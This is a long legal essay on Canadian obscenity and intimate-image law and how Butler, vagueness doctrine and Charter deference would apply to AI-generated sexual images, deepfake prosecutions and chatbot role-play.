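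Wide availability would not help a provider much either. It might show that Canadians have come to tolerate this material, but Dickson warned in Towne Cinema that people sometimes tolerate things that do harm.

### Gonthier on manner and medium

Justice Gonthier's separate opinion in Butler contains the fullest discussion of pictures as pictures. He thought that Sopinka's categories considered only the content of a scene and neglected its representation, meaning how the material shows that content to people. On this view, as Robertson explains, an act that consenting adults may lawfully perform can become obscene when someone represents it. The harm comes from the combination of content and representation.

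Gonthier illustrated this with an explicit portrayal of a couple making love, which is not obscene under Sopinka's scheme. In a book, it would concern almost nobody. In a magazine or film, the likelihood of harm is higher but still low, and on a poster the portrayal is "already more troublesome". He thought it might well be obscene on a billboard, because the image has no surrounding story and passers-by cannot avoid it.

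This supports the view that an invented person can be degraded, since a synthetic image is still a representation. Gonthier attributed the danger of representation to the image's "power of suggestion". A photorealistic video made by a model may have as much of that power as a filmed one, particularly if viewers cannot tell the difference. A cartoon of the same scene would probably have less. Gonthier would presumably have considered how real the image looked and whether it was labelled as machine-made. Sopinka's categories include neither factor.

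Gonthier's scale, which runs from private and chosen to public and unavoidable, is harder to apply to the way people use AI systems. A picture seen only by the person who asked for it is close to the book, however realistic it is. If the user posts it to a feed where strangers scroll past it, the same picture is closer to the billboard. Sexual role-play in text would fall at the harmless end because it consists of words. But a companion chatbot that addresses the user by name, remembers last week's conversation and answers at once may well be more suggestive than a paragraph in a novel, and Gonthier's reasoning would allow a court to consider that.

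Only two of the nine judges signed this opinion. Sopinka, writing for the other seven, said that material does not become obscene because of who sees it or where or how it is shown. He left those matters to provincial rules on cinemas and other public places. A prosecutor therefore cannot use the billboard example to prove that ordinary AI erotica is obscene. Gonthier's opinion is more useful for degrading material, where a court must assess the risk of harm anyway and can reasonably consider how forcefully the picture presents its message.

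### The work as a whole

The artistic defence requires a court to consider "the work as a whole". In Brodie the work was a novel, and in Butler it was a film or a magazine. Each had a beginning and an end fixed by its maker, so a judge could compare the sexual scenes with the rest. Judges have looked at the plot, character development and camera work.

The lack of a plot need not defeat the defence for a single generated image, since a painting has none either and Sopinka allowed for non-literary purposes. But a court would have less evidence to assess, and would have to rely on composition, caption and setting. The parties could also dispute what counts as the work. If an artist exhibits forty generated pictures about the way advertising treats women, and three of them are degrading, it seems fair to judge the forty together. If she posts one of the three by itself, the prosecution will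 argue that the single picture is the work. The two hundred versions she rejected are not part of the work in either case, because she never presented them to anybody.

The obvious way to decide whether an image without performers is obscene is to look at what the accused published or distributed. This fits the statute, which defines obscenity as a property of a "publication". According to Robertson, courts have read that word broadly enough to include sex devices, so it should also cover an image file.

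The test is much harder to apply to a chat. Suppose a user and a chatbot spend three months on a novel-length fantasy story that includes several degrading sexual scenes. The story has no planned ending, and the chatbot has no theme that the scenes might serve. The prosecution would put the worst exchanges before the court, and the defence would file the entire log. Those exchanges might fail the test if judged alone, but the log as a whole might easily pass, because sex may not be a dominant characteristic of a story that is mostly about other things.

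If the user posts an extract online, the extract is the publication, and he cannot defend it by pointing to the rest of the conversation, which nobody else has seen. If the accused is the provider, which supplied every reply one at a time, the better unit is probably the whole conversation, since the user read it in that form. But a provider could then dilute any amount of degrading material with enough small talk, so a court would be likely to look for a distinct episode within the chat instead.

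The internal necessities test also presupposes somebody with a purpose. In Brodie, Justice Judson wrote that a "serious-minded author" must have freedom. In a collaborative story, the user may be that author, even if the model wrote most of the sentences. If the chatbot adds a degrading scene that the user neither wanted nor needed for the story, it is hard to identify an artistic purpose that made the scene necessary.

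### Obscenity charges in Nova Scotia

These questions have stayed theoretical partly because prosecutors seldom use section 163. Benedet surveyed the available cases from the twenty years after Butler. In the last fifteen of those years, she found only one reported conviction for the sexist and violent commercial pornography that the judgment had described. She supports Butler's approach and regrets this result. She attributes it to the Court's narrow description of the harm and to the growing normality of sexualised violence, which makes obscenity harder for judges and juries to recognise.

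The offence has come back into use in at least one case involving AI. Between November 2023 and February 2024, a man in Halifax, whom the court calls M.S.K., copied photographs of five women from social media. He had gone to high school with them but was not their friend. He used software, including tools called Undress and Clothoff.io, to make the women appear naked, and sent the results to some of them and to another person. On 13 March 2025 he pleaded guilty to criminal harassment and to sending an obscene picture under section 163(1), according to the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia. A year later Judge Duffy acquitted him of a separate intimate-image charge.

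The plea shows that prosecutors were willing to treat AI-made nudes as obscene and that one defendant did not contest it. It settles no legal question, because nobody argued about the meaning of "undue" or called evidence of harm, and Judge Duffy mentioned the obscenity count only as background in the 2026 reasons.

A contested trial could have gone the other way. All of Butler's categories require explicit sex, and a picture of a woman standing naked may not qualify. Even if it does, the picture may not show anything violent or degrading. The women were humiliated by what M.S.K. did with their faces, not by anything the images showed happening to them. The harm identified in Butler was that viewers might go on to mistreat other women, which only indirectly describes the wrong done to these five. The prosecution would have a better argument under Labaye, since a woman who opens a message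 and finds a fake nude of herself has been confronted with something she did not choose to see. Even so, a court would have to decide whether an injury to a few recipients is the kind of harm to society that obscenity law requires.

A much larger Nova Scotia prosecution followed in 2026, with 79 unproven charges that include publishing obscene material. If the obscenity counts go to a contested trial, the prosecution will have to prove that the material meets the statutory definition. It did not have to prove this in M.S.K.'s case because of his plea.

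## Vagueness and the requirement that limits be prescribed by law

Donald Butler argued that the definition of obscenity was too vague for anyone to apply. If he had been right, the government would have lost without any argument about harm, because section 1 of the Charter can save only a limit that is "prescribed by law". Judges had spent thirty years interpreting the word "undue" in the definition, and Justice Sopinka then had to add a set of categories to make sense of their decisions.

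### Fair notice and official discretion

The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Interpreting Section 7 of the Charter* (2008) quotes the constitutional scholar Peter Hogg's two reasons for striking down vague laws. People cannot easily obey a rule without fair notice of what it forbids, and officials without a clear standard may enforce it arbitrarily. For example, a video shop owner needs to know which tapes she may stock, and a customs officer needs a basis for deciding which parcels of books to seize.

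Vagueness is different from overbreadth. A ban on every AI-generated picture of a human being would be clear but far too broad. Courts deal with breadth mainly under minimal impairment, although vague laws often turn out to be too broad as well, because cautious people avoid even lawful expression when they cannot tell what is prohibited.

A defendant who could go to prison may also raise vagueness under section 7 of the Charter, which protects life, liberty and security of the person. The standard is the same as under section 1, and it is not demanding.

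### How "undue" passed

Under the test Sopinka took from earlier cases, a law fails if it is "so obscure as to be incapable of interpretation with any degree of precision", and passes if it gives judges "an intelligible standard". In the extracts reproduced by York University, he called words like "undue" an inevitable part of the law. He noted that the Criminal Code also left "indecent", "immoral" and "scurrilous" undefined, though he did not rule on whether those provisions were valid. Courts had read "undue" in different ways, but this did not matter because, as Robertson summarises the point, a flexible term is not necessarily vague.

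Sopinka found the intelligible standard in the earlier judgments "as supplemented by these reasons", so the definition that survived came partly from the judgment that upheld it. He needed to supplement the earlier judgments because he had already conceded that the confusion among the older tests left the definition open to attack. He said the Court must clear up that confusion, if it could, before testing the law against the Charter.

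The Supreme Court of Canada gave a fuller account of vagueness a little over four months later, in *R. v. Nova Scotia Pharmaceutical Society et al. (No. 2)* (1992). Prosecutors had charged pharmacies, their associations and several individuals with conspiring to lessen competition "unduly" in the province's retail drug trade. The trial court found "unduly" too vague and quashed the charges, but an appeal court restored them. Justice Gonthier, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court that included Sopinka, upheld the offence. He held that a law is unconstitutionally vague only when it is too imprecise to offer "sufficient guidance for legal debate".

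This test requires wording precise enough for lawyers to argue about which side of the line a case falls on and for a judge to reason to a decision, though no one has to know the answer in advance. Gonthier was similarly practical about fair notice. Few people have read the homicide provisions of the Criminal Code, but everyone knows that the law punishes killing, and he counted that general awareness as notice. As for officials, he was concerned about laws so imprecise that a decision to prosecute would automatically lead to a conviction.

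The Centre for Constitutional Studies finds it ironic that this standard is itself rather vague, and finds it hard to imagine many laws that would fail it. A few laws have failed it. In R v Morales, later in 1992, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let judges refuse bail whenever detention was necessary in the "public interest", because the phrase had no settled meaning and could cover almost anything. In 1986, an Ontario court struck down the offence of exhibiting a "disgusting object" in a case about an art display at a Toronto bookshop.

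The formula Sopinka used in *Butler* mentioned only "the judiciary", but the Court has since put more weight on people other than judges. In a 2004 case about parents who use force to discipline children, Chief Justice McLachlin held that a law must set an intelligible standard for citizens and for the officials who enforce it. Riverview Legal's *Void for Vagueness Doctrine (Charter)* quotes the passage.

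### Crerar's charge of judicial legislation

That narrower formula is one reason some lawyers found Butler unsatisfying. In *The Darker Corners*, published five years after the ruling, Crerar argues that the Court rewrote a law it should have struck down. He accepts that no statute can be completely certain and that judges must interpret, but he thinks a judge who spends a quarter of the judgment creating a definition has begun to legislate. He also thinks the comparison with "indecent" and "scurrilous" showed only that the Criminal Code contained other vague provisions.

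Crerar illustrates the lack of notice with a corner store owner who cannot tell which of the magazines she sells are obscene. If she sold videos, approval by a provincial film board would not protect her. Butler was in a worse position, because the statute gave him little guidance when police raided his shop in 1987. The Court supplied that guidance in 1992. His lawyers had prepared their case against the words Parliament enacted, but the Court tested a definition that it had just written. It ordered a new trial, at which, Crerar reports, Butler was convicted.

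Crerar cites evidence on discretion from both before and after the ruling. Officials applying Canada's censorship laws had acted against books by Andrea Dworkin, a prominent feminist opponent of pornography, and against *Not a Love Story*, a documentary made to criticise it. By the end of 1996, Little Sisters, a gay and lesbian bookshop in Vancouver, had spent about $600,000 on its case against customs officers who kept seizing its stock. A later acquittal or court victory does not refund such costs or undo an arrest.

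Crerar would have preferred the approach of Justice Helper, who dissented in the Manitoba Court of Appeal and would have sent the definition back to Parliament. Crerar suggests that legislators could have borrowed from the more detailed obscenity statutes of Florida or Ohio.

The best reply is that Sopinka organised and narrowed an existing standard. He did not invent the category of degrading material, which Canadian judges had been condemning for about a decade. He did make clear that explicit sex without violence or degradation was generally lawful, which had been in serious doubt after the Manitoba majority convicted Butler on all 250 counts. Applying the word "undue" also requires a judgment of degree. Parliament could have listed forbidden acts in 1959, but it chose a term that courts would have to work out over time. Its two attempts in the 1980s to write something more precise failed.

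The reply answers the concern about fair notice better than the concern about official discretion. Butler reopened his shop two months after police had emptied it, so he had good reason to expect that his stock might be found illegal. But a judge who has the precedents and hears several days of argument can interpret "undue" much more easily than a customs officer inspecting a crate of paperbacks. Crerar's examples suggest that the categories did little to help the officer.

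### A fake nude in Ontario

Even on the generous view, judges can repair a law only so far. Sopinka read an open-ended word in a way that narrowed what the state could punish. Two recent courts were instead asked to broaden an offence by stretching a fairly specific phrase.

Section 162.1 of the Criminal Code, in force since 2015, makes it an offence to knowingly share an "intimate image" of a person without that person's consent. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Until July 2026, an intimate image meant "a visual recording of a person made by any means". The person had to be nude, exposing "his or her" genitals or anal region or "her breasts", or engaged in explicit sexual activity. The person also had to have a reasonable expectation of privacy, both when the recording was made and when the accused shared it.

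In R v NK (2025), a husband in Burlington, Ontario, was charged after someone sent pictures of his wife to an unknown man over Snapchat. In one she wore only a bra, and another showed her head digitally placed on a naked body that was not hers. The White Hatter's *Deepfake Nudes and the Law* (2025), a commentary by online-safety educators, reports that the couple's daughter found the images on his phone.

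Justice Brian Puddington acquitted him. The bra photograph did not show enough nudity, and the other picture did not show the wife's body. He reasoned that Parliament would not have written "the person" and "his or her" if it had meant to include fakes. He also cited the Online Harms Act, a failed federal bill that would have covered images presenting someone as nude "in a reasonably convincing manner". He read that wording as at least partly an acknowledgment that section 162.1 did not cover fake images. CP24's *Man accused of sharing fake nude image of wife did not commit* (2025) reports that Puddington called the conduct "morally reprehensible and, frankly, obscene", but left it to Parliament to make it a crime.

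The White Hatter thought that the judge could have read "made by any means" to include synthetic images. It relied on R v Salituro, a 1991 case in which the Supreme Court said that judges may adapt the common law in small steps as society changes. But the common law is made by judges, and their power to update it does not let them add new conduct to section 162.1, an offence that Parliament defined by statute.

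### Dunn, Diab and the words "visual recording"

Dunn (2024) surveyed Canada's intimate-image laws before any court had ruled on whether section 162.1 covered synthetic images. She concluded that, on a plain reading, it covered only authentic ones. She contrasted it with the child pornography offence, which applies to any "visual representation" and so includes synthetic pictures. She suggested that legislatures consider rewriting their definitions.

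Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agreed with her about the plain reading but not about the result. Criminal courts usually read offences narrowly, but Diab pointed out that the Supreme Court had not done so in R v Paré (1987), where a narrow reading would have produced arbitrary results or defeated the law's purpose. He thought it would make little sense if a man could post a nude of his partner and escape conviction by doctoring it first, or if a grainy but genuine photograph were criminal and a more convincing fake were not.

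Both scholars agreed about the harm but disagreed about whether a court may set aside the apparent meaning of a criminal offence to prevent it. Paré gives Diab some support, but the question there was whether a killing that came minutes after another crime was close enough to it to fall within the words "while committing". Extending "while" to the next few minutes is a smaller step than extending "recording of a person" to a body that no camera recorded.

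### The ruling in R v MSK

The Provincial Court of Nova Scotia heard these arguments in full in February 2026. M.S.K. had already pleaded guilty to harassment and obscenity over his fake nudes of former schoolmates, which left only the charge under section 162.1. The lawyers agreed on the facts and called no witnesses, so the trial was almost entirely about the definition.

The prosecution relied on R v Walsh, in which the Ontario Court of Appeal held in 2021 that a FaceTime call was a visual recording even if nobody could replay it, and refused to tie the offence to outdated technology. A government working group's recommendation from 2013, before the offence existed, also supported the prosecution. The group had advised against requiring that an image be unaltered, because such a requirement would give defendants an easy excuse. The prosecution also asked whether retouching a fingernail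 would be enough to make a recording a fake, if any alteration could do so.

The defence replied that FaceTime was just another form of video, whereas generative AI creates a picture of something that never happened. It argued that Parliament could not have had such tools in mind when it passed the law, and that the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia had legislated expressly for fake images while Canada had not. It also argued that a person must have fair notice before the state can convict them.

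Judge Bronwyn Duffy of the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia accepted much of the prosecution's case. She agreed that nothing in the section expressly required an image to be "real". She also found that the women had a reasonable expectation of privacy, since posting an ordinary clothed photograph on Facebook does not invite anyone to turn it into a nude. But she acquitted M.S.K. on this charge for two reasons. First, Parliament was considering a bill to criminalise sexual deepfakes, after earlier attempts to do so, which suggested that the existing offence did not cover them. Second, she was concerned about notice. She held that extending "visual recording of a person" to a nude body "entirely generated by AI" was a job for Parliament.

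Her point about the bills is less persuasive than the language of the section and the lack of notice. Legislators sometimes amend a law to remove doubt, as the prosecution argued, and under the federal Interpretation Act an amendment is not by itself a declaration that the old law was different. But Parliament had used "representation" for images of children in 1993 and chose "recording" for images of adults two decades later, so a reader comparing the two would reasonably conclude that Parliament meant "recording" to be narrower.

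The holding also leaves some of Diab's concerns unresolved. Judge Duffy ruled on bodies that AI had generated in full. A genuine nude with a retouched fingernail still records the person's body, and it would be surprising if a court acquitted someone who shared it. A genuine nude that software has substantially reshaped is a harder case. Neither ruling decides that case or binds courts elsewhere in Canada.

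Neither judge found section 162.1 too vague. Its words gave ample guidance for legal debate, and the prosecution lost the argument over what they meant. Even when a statute is clear enough to be valid, fair notice can therefore protect a defendant by discouraging a judge from broadening it after the defendant has acted. The federal justice minister, Sean Fraser, similarly said in remarks recorded by openparliament.ca that courts recognise they cannot rewrite the offences in the Criminal Code. The amended definition came into force on 18 July 2026, as Marck notes, too late to apply to M.S.K.'s conduct in 2023 and 2024.

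### Testing possible wording for AI output

To avoid these problems, a legislature must choose words that describe synthetic images and that people can understand. It could use "degrading", "nearly nude" or "likely to be mistaken for a visual recording", all of which would probably survive a vagueness challenge, though for different reasons.

"Degrading" is the term most open to argument, and Sopinka acknowledged a range of opinion about what it covers. But Butler's description of subordination and humiliation, together with the requirement of a substantial risk of harm, provides enough basis for legal argument. The word is safest from a vagueness challenge in a law that also refers to explicit sex. A statute banning "degrading" AI images of any kind might cover a cartoon of a premier as a pig, and a judge could not simply apply Butler's meaning.

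Breadth would be a more likely objection than vagueness. In Saskatchewan v Whatcott (2013), the Supreme Court struck out part of a hate speech law that applied to material which "ridicules, belittles or otherwise affronts the dignity of" a group. People understand those words well enough, but the Court removed them because they covered a great deal of speech that was merely offensive.

"Nearly nude" describes what a picture shows and requires no judgment about its message, so it should pass the vagueness test more easily. Dunn notes that British Columbia and Prince Edward Island already use the idea in their statutes that let people sue over intimate images. The bra photograph in NK shows why a legislature might want it. People would dispute whether it covers swimwear, sheer fabric and strategically placed objects, but courts routinely settle such disputes, and in a criminal case a real ambiguity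 would favour the accused. The greater danger is again breadth. The British Columbia law applies only if the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Without a similar limit, or a rule about consent, a ban on AI images of nearly nude people would cover an AI-generated bikini advertisement.

Courts can also apply the phrase "likely to be mistaken for a visual recording" by asking how the image would strike an ordinary viewer. Canadian judges already make a similar judgment when they decide whether one trademark is likely to cause confusion with another. A legislature could still usefully specify who the viewer is and how closely they are looking, because an image that fools someone scrolling on a phone may not fool someone who enlarges it and counts the fingers.

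A photorealistic deepfake posted under the heading "AI-generated" is not very likely to be mistaken for a recording, at least by anyone who reads the heading. Yet Dunn argues that it can still violate the sexual integrity of the person depicted, as can a deepfake that is slightly glitchy or that places a realistic likeness in outer space. She would cover all of these but not crude drawings. Manitoba's civil statute refers to an image that falsely depicts a person "in a reasonably convincing manner". This wording may suit her purpose better because it concerns how the likeness looks rather than whether anyone believes it.

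When Parliament was considering its 2026 amendment, witnesses told the justice committee that the proposed definition was too narrow and might miss unrealistic images or ones where the person was not fully nude, according to Unpublished's *Justice minister open to expanding definition of sexual deepfakes* (2026). That is a serious complaint about policy, but it does not make a definition unconstitutionally vague, since precise wording often leaves something out. Several provinces, for instance, refer to "altered" images. Dunn thinks courts should apply this term to pictures generated from scratch, but warns that some may insist on an identifiable original.

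A law against "inappropriate" or "harmful" AI output, with no definition and no connection to sex, violence or a particular kind of injury, would be at serious risk of being found too vague. It would resemble the "public interest" rule in Morales, since an official could apply it to nearly anything and a judge would have little basis for interpreting it. Courts would probably look for a narrower meaning first, as Sopinka did, but he was interpreting "undue exploitation of sex", which was at least limited to a specific subject.

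A legal term that is clear enough for a judge may still be a poor instruction for an automated filter, because no one can argue about whether the term applies before the filter blocks an image.

### Company policies and regulators' codes

Many of the rules that users encounter come from AI providers. A company may forbid "sexually suggestive" images without defining the term, or block a prompt one day and accept it the next. Such vagueness or inconsistency does not give rise to a Charter claim, because a company's content policy is not law.

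For the same reason, a government cannot rely on a company's policy to justify a limit of its own. Suppose officials privately pressed a provider to refuse lawful requests, and the provider changed its policy. If a court found the government responsible for the restriction, the government would need to point to a law that prescribed it, not to the company's terms of service.

Guidelines and codes written by public bodies sometimes count as law. The leading case is Greater Vancouver Transportation Authority v Canadian Federation of Students (2009). Two public transit authorities in British Columbia accepted commercial advertisements on their buses but refused political ones, so they turned away a students' group that wanted to encourage young people to vote and a teachers' union with a message about education. The rule appeared only in the authorities' own advertising policies. Justice Deschamps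 held that such a policy can count as law if a statute authorises it, it sets out a general rule that is meant to bind people, and it is accessible and precise enough. A document meant only for internal use, to guide staff in interpreting or applying other rules, does not qualify.

The bus policies met this test, so the transit authorities could try to justify them under section 1, but the attempt failed. The Court could not see how a political message on the side of a bus made public transport less safe or welcoming.

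In Little Sisters (2000), the Supreme Court treated the manual that customs officers used to identify obscene imports as an internal aid, not as law. To defend seizing a book, officials had to show that it met the definition of obscenity in the Criminal Code, not just that the manual called for the seizure.

A future regulator of AI services could issue either kind of document. If Parliament authorised it to issue a code on sexual output, and providers faced penalties for breaking it, the code would very likely be law once published. The government could then rely on the code's details to show that a broad statutory duty was clear enough, but a challenger could attack those details too. If the regulator only published suggestions that providers were free to ignore, these would not be a limit prescribed by law, and the government would have to defend the statute as Parliament wrote it. The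 document's name would matter less than how the regulator used it. A "guideline" that the regulator enforced against every company that departed from it would look much like the bus policies.

Parliament might also require each provider to write and follow its own policy on degrading images. The duty to have a policy would be clear, but the companies would decide what users could not make, and one service could refuse a request that another allowed under the same Act. If a user challenged the arrangement, the government would have difficulty showing that the limit she faced was prescribed by law.

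## Deference to Parliament when proof of harm is disputed

A law that gives an intelligible standard must still pass the Oakes test, which starts with the law's purpose. Butler's side argued that section 163 made the state a "moral custodian" in sexual matters, according to Robertson. Sopinka agreed that conventional morality alone could not justify the ban, but he still considered morality relevant because much of the criminal law rests on ideas of right and wrong. Parliament could act on a moral view if it had a basis in Charter values.

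Sopinka relied on the value of equality. He wrote that violent and degrading material threatens women's equality by damaging their sense of self-worth and influencing how men treat them. Part of this reasoning came from Red Hot Video, a 1985 British Columbia case. Cameron quotes Justice Anderson's warning in that case that such material creates a "social climate" in which men act callously towards women. Sopinka also thought the growth of the pornography industry had made the concern more pressing than when Parliament passed the law.

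### Whether the Court changed the law's purpose

The 1959 definition of obscenity mentions neither women nor equality, so critics could accuse Sopinka of giving the law a new purpose. In Big M Drug Mart, the 1985 Sunday-closing case, the Court had held that a law's purpose is what the legislature intended when it passed the law. Parliament had passed the Sunday law to enforce the Christian Sabbath, so the government could not defend it as a way of giving workers a day off.

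Sopinka had two answers, which Moon sets out and criticises in *R. v. Butler*, an article published the following year. First, Sopinka said that Parliament had always aimed to protect society from the effects of obscene material, and that only the understanding of those effects had changed. In 1959 people called the effect moral corruption, which he considered "inextricably linked" with harm. Second, he said that the community standards test allowed for a "shift in emphasis", because what Canadians regard as harmful changes over time.

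Moon cites the legal historian John McLaren, who concluded from the parliamentary debates that the justice minister of 1959 wanted to toughen the law. The minister expected judges to keep applying the old Hicklin test, which focused on depravity and corruption, to serious literature and art.

Six months after Butler, the Supreme Court of Canada rejected the same argument in *R. v. Zundel* (1992). Prosecutors had charged Zundel, who published a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, with spreading false news likely to injure "a public interest", and they defended the offence as a protection against racism. Four of the seven judges, including Sopinka, struck it down. The offence was originally meant to protect nobles from slander, and the majority refused to let the government assign it a modern purpose. The three dissenters used almost the same reasoning as Butler, arguing that the words "public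 interest" permitted a shift in emphasis.

The rulings in Butler and Zundel are just about compatible. Obscenity law had always been concerned with what sexual material does to its audience, whereas the false news offence originally had nothing to do with minorities. But this is a difference of degree, and Justice Sopinka was probably generous to Parliament in Butler.

*Zundel* also requires the government to identify the specific problem a law is meant to address. The majority said that if protecting the public from harm were a sufficient aim, virtually any law would pass the first part of the *Oakes* test.

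Parliament could avoid the argument about history by stating its purpose in a new statute on AI-generated sexual material, but the purpose would still have to be one that the courts would accept. "Preventing AI harms" is about as general as the aim that the Court rejected in *Zundel*. A minister who told Parliament that AI-generated erotica was revolting, or that it cheapened sex, would be describing a purpose that *Butler* excludes.

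Public support would not make that purpose valid. Crerar cites a study of Canadian political values in which more than half of the public favoured censoring sexually explicit films, even after interviewers reminded them about freedom of expression. If majority disapproval were enough, Parliament could ban the ordinary explicit material that Sopinka said Canadians generally tolerate. Lawmakers may feel disgust, and many who supported the obscenity law surely did, but the government needs a separate reason that would justify the law on its own.

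### The reports behind the reasonable basis

At the next step, rational connection, Sopinka had two conflicting Canadian inquiries to draw on. A parliamentary committee reported in 1978 that pornography posed a "clear and unquestionable danger". The Fraser Committee, which the government appointed to study pornography and prostitution, found in 1985 that the research was "so inadequate and chaotic that no consistent body of information has been established" (quoted in Crerar).

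The Supreme Court of Canada also cited inquiries from Toronto, Australia, New Zealand and the United States. The American inquiry, the Meese Commission of 1986, gave Sopinka his most direct support. It found a causal relationship between substantial exposure to sexually violent material and antisocial acts of sexual violence. That finding did not cover Butler's middle category, material that is degrading but not violent.

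Sopinka conceded that a direct link between obscenity and harm might be "difficult, if not impossible, to establish", but he thought it reasonable to presume that exposure to images changes attitudes and beliefs. He then cited Irwin Toy, the case on advertising to children, in which the Court had said that judges should not second-guess a legislature's reasonable assessment of conflicting scientific evidence. The question was therefore whether Parliament had a reasonable basis for fearing harm, and he found that it did.

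Sopinka's argument depends on two claims, that images affect attitudes and that those attitudes lead to the mistreatment of women. The presumption about images supports only the first claim. For the second, he relied mainly on deference, accepting Parliament's judgment because it was reasonable, not because the evidence had persuaded him that it was correct.

### An illustration: a claim with a 30 percent chance of being true

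The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Parliament bans degrading sexual images of people who do not exist, on the theory that they make viewers more likely to mistreat women. A fair-minded reader reviews all the studies and estimates a 30 percent chance that the theory is true.

Under Butler, the government has to prove that a legislature could reasonably fear the harm. A judge who thinks the theory is only 30 percent likely to be true might still be 90 percent sure that the fear is reasonable, because sensible people often act on a 30 percent chance of something serious, such as a fire or a flood. The judge can then uphold this part of the government's case without lowering the standard of proof. If the government had to prove the theory itself on the balance of probabilities, it would lose, because 30 percent is less than half. A woman suing an AI company on the same theory would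 lose for the same reason.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the theory is true, and that the ban would prevent 100 assaults a year if it is true and none if it is false. The expected benefit is 30 assaults prevented a year, which a legislature would be foolish to ignore. A court should also use 30 in the final balance of the Oakes test. If it accepts the fear as reasonable at the second step, and then weighs the law at the last step as though it would certainly prevent 100 assaults, it gives the government the benefit of the doubt twice. Butler comes close to this. Sopinka referred to "the gravity of the harm" when he compared the ban with milder measures, although he had accepted earlier that the harm was unproven.

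No Canadian court has set a minimum probability of harm, and judges don't reason in percentages. The evidence behind an estimate would also matter. An estimate of thirty percent is closer to a guess if nobody has studied the question than if it rests on forty studies with mixed results. A legislature that could easily have learned more has a weaker claim to deference.

An obscenity prosecutor has to prove the risk of harm beyond reasonable doubt, and would probably fail at 30 percent. Parliament could avoid this by writing an offence that lists forbidden content and leaves harm out of the definition. The prosecutor would then only have to prove that an image matched the list. The government would have to address harm only in a constitutional challenge, by showing once that its fear was reasonable. A court ought to look more closely at Parliament's evidence for such an offence.

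### Tobacco, elections and hate speech

The Supreme Court has spent three decades working out how far to extend the deference it showed Parliament in Butler. It made its first major correction in RJR-MacDonald v Canada (1995), when tobacco companies challenged a federal ban on nearly all tobacco advertising. Nobody seriously doubted that smoking kills people, but the parties disputed whether advertising makes people smoke more, and the government had no conclusive proof that it does.

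Justice McLachlin accepted the connection between the law's restrictions and reduced smoking as a matter of reason and common sense, except for the ban on putting tobacco logos on other goods, such as cigarette lighters. She still held the advertising ban invalid, and the Court agreed by five votes to four. The government had not shown that a partial ban, perhaps on advertisements that link smoking to an attractive way of life, would be less effective than a total one. It had also withheld documents about the alternatives. She called justification "a process of demonstration" and refused to accept Parliament's view "simply on the basis that the problem is serious and the solution difficult". Justice Sopinka joined her reasons.

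Justice La Forest, dissenting, thought Parliament should not have to wait for definitive social science before acting against tobacco, which kills thousands of people a year. Parliament later passed a narrower law that allowed some factual advertising, and a unanimous Court upheld it in 2007.

In RJR-MacDonald, the Supreme Court kept the standard for rational connection almost as low as it had been in Butler, but required a stronger justification from the government at minimal impairment. This is hard to reconcile with the view that deference should track the evidence, because the evidence of harm was far stronger for tobacco than for pornography. The most likely explanation is that the tobacco ban covered nearly all advertising, while the ban in Butler left most sexual material legal.

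The next three cases were about elections. In Thomson Newspapers v Canada (1998), newspapers challenged a law against publishing new opinion polls during the last three days of a federal campaign. Crerar notes that an Ontario court had upheld the blackout in 1995 by relying on Butler's apprehension of harm. The Supreme Court struck it down five to three. The government feared that inaccurate polls would mislead voters at the last minute, but it had little evidence that this happened. Justice Bastarache presumed that Canadian voters were mature enough to cope with an inaccurate poll. He saw no vulnerable group that needed protection, and the law restricted political information that voters wanted.

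Six years later, Bastarache wrote for the majority that upheld spending limits in Harper v Canada (2004). The limits stopped groups other than parties and candidates from spending more than $150,000 nationally on election advertising. The government argued that without them, wealthy groups could drown out everyone else. The evidence was again inconclusive, but he held that courts may rely on a reasoned apprehension of harm in such cases. The three dissenters saw no evidence that wealthy groups were dominating elections and pointed out that the limit was too low to buy a full-page advertisement in the country's major newspapers for a single day.

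In R v Bryan (2007), the Court upheld by five to four a ban on publishing election results in places where people were still voting. A man in British Columbia had posted results from Atlantic Canada online before polls closed in the west. The government relied partly on a survey asking Canadians whether it was fair for some voters to know results that others did not. Justice Abella, dissenting, considered the evidence of harm speculative. Parliament repealed the ban seven years later.

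A royal commission on elections supplied evidence in Thomson Newspapers, Harper and Bryan, yet the government lost the first case and won the other two, so the quality of the evidence cannot by itself explain the results. In Thomson Newspapers, the government was trying to keep information from voters for their own good, whereas the majorities in Harper and Bryan were protecting fairness between voters. Harm to that fairness is partly a matter of perception.

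In Saskatchewan v Whatcott (2013), the Court returned to material much closer to Butler's when it considered flyers attacking gay people that William Whatcott had delivered to homes in Saskatchewan. Justice Rothstein, writing for a unanimous Court, accepted that a precise causal link between hateful expression and discrimination is hard to trace. He held that the legislature could nonetheless act on a reasonable apprehension of societal harm, and upheld the ban on material exposing a group to hatred. Despite this deference, the Court struck down the wording about ridicule and affronts to dignity, because the legislature had no comparable reason to fear harm from expression that fell short of hatred.

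### What Taylor adds about uncertainty

The Court's most recent detailed discussion of uncertain evidence is in Taylor, the 2026 ruling on a pandemic travel ban. Kimberley Taylor, who lived in Nova Scotia, tried to enter Newfoundland and Labrador in May 2020 after her mother's sudden death. Officials turned her away but granted her an exemption ten days later. According to BLG's *Extreme circumstances call for extreme measures* (2026), the judges disagreed about the source of her right to travel, but all found that the province had justified the restriction.

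The majority saw no need to add the precautionary principle to the Oakes test, as the province and several interveners had urged. It said repeatedly that courts should not judge such decisions with hindsight. A representative of the civil liberties association that had joined the challenge told Canadian Lawyer that the ruling was the Court's first in-depth look at how the uncertainty of the pandemic affects constitutional review.

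A government defending an AI law would cite Taylor, but the comparison is imperfect. The province in Taylor faced a new virus, a vulnerable population and a health system that could have collapsed within weeks, and it had repealed the restrictions before the first appeal was heard. BLG reports that the majority found the measure "carefully tailored", and that bans of this kind will generally be unjustifiable outside a crisis. Courts have less reason to show the same deference to a permanent criminal offence passed after years of debate.

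The rule against hindsight protects the decision lawmakers made at the time, but a prosecution might follow ten years later, when more studies are available. In Canada v Bedford (2013), a case about prostitution offences, the Court allowed trial judges to revisit a settled constitutional question if new evidence "fundamentally shifts the parameters of the debate". An AI law passed on little evidence could therefore be open to a second challenge once researchers know more.

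The Court does not always defer to legislatures on election advertising, even though it deferred to Parliament in Harper. In March 2025 it struck down, by five to four, Ontario's limit on third-party political advertising in the year before an election. The majority found that the limit allowed political parties to drown out other voices, and that the province had not justified this. The Court decided the case under the right to vote because Ontario had used the notwithstanding clause to shield its law from the guarantee of free expression.

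### Deference and a technology with a thin record

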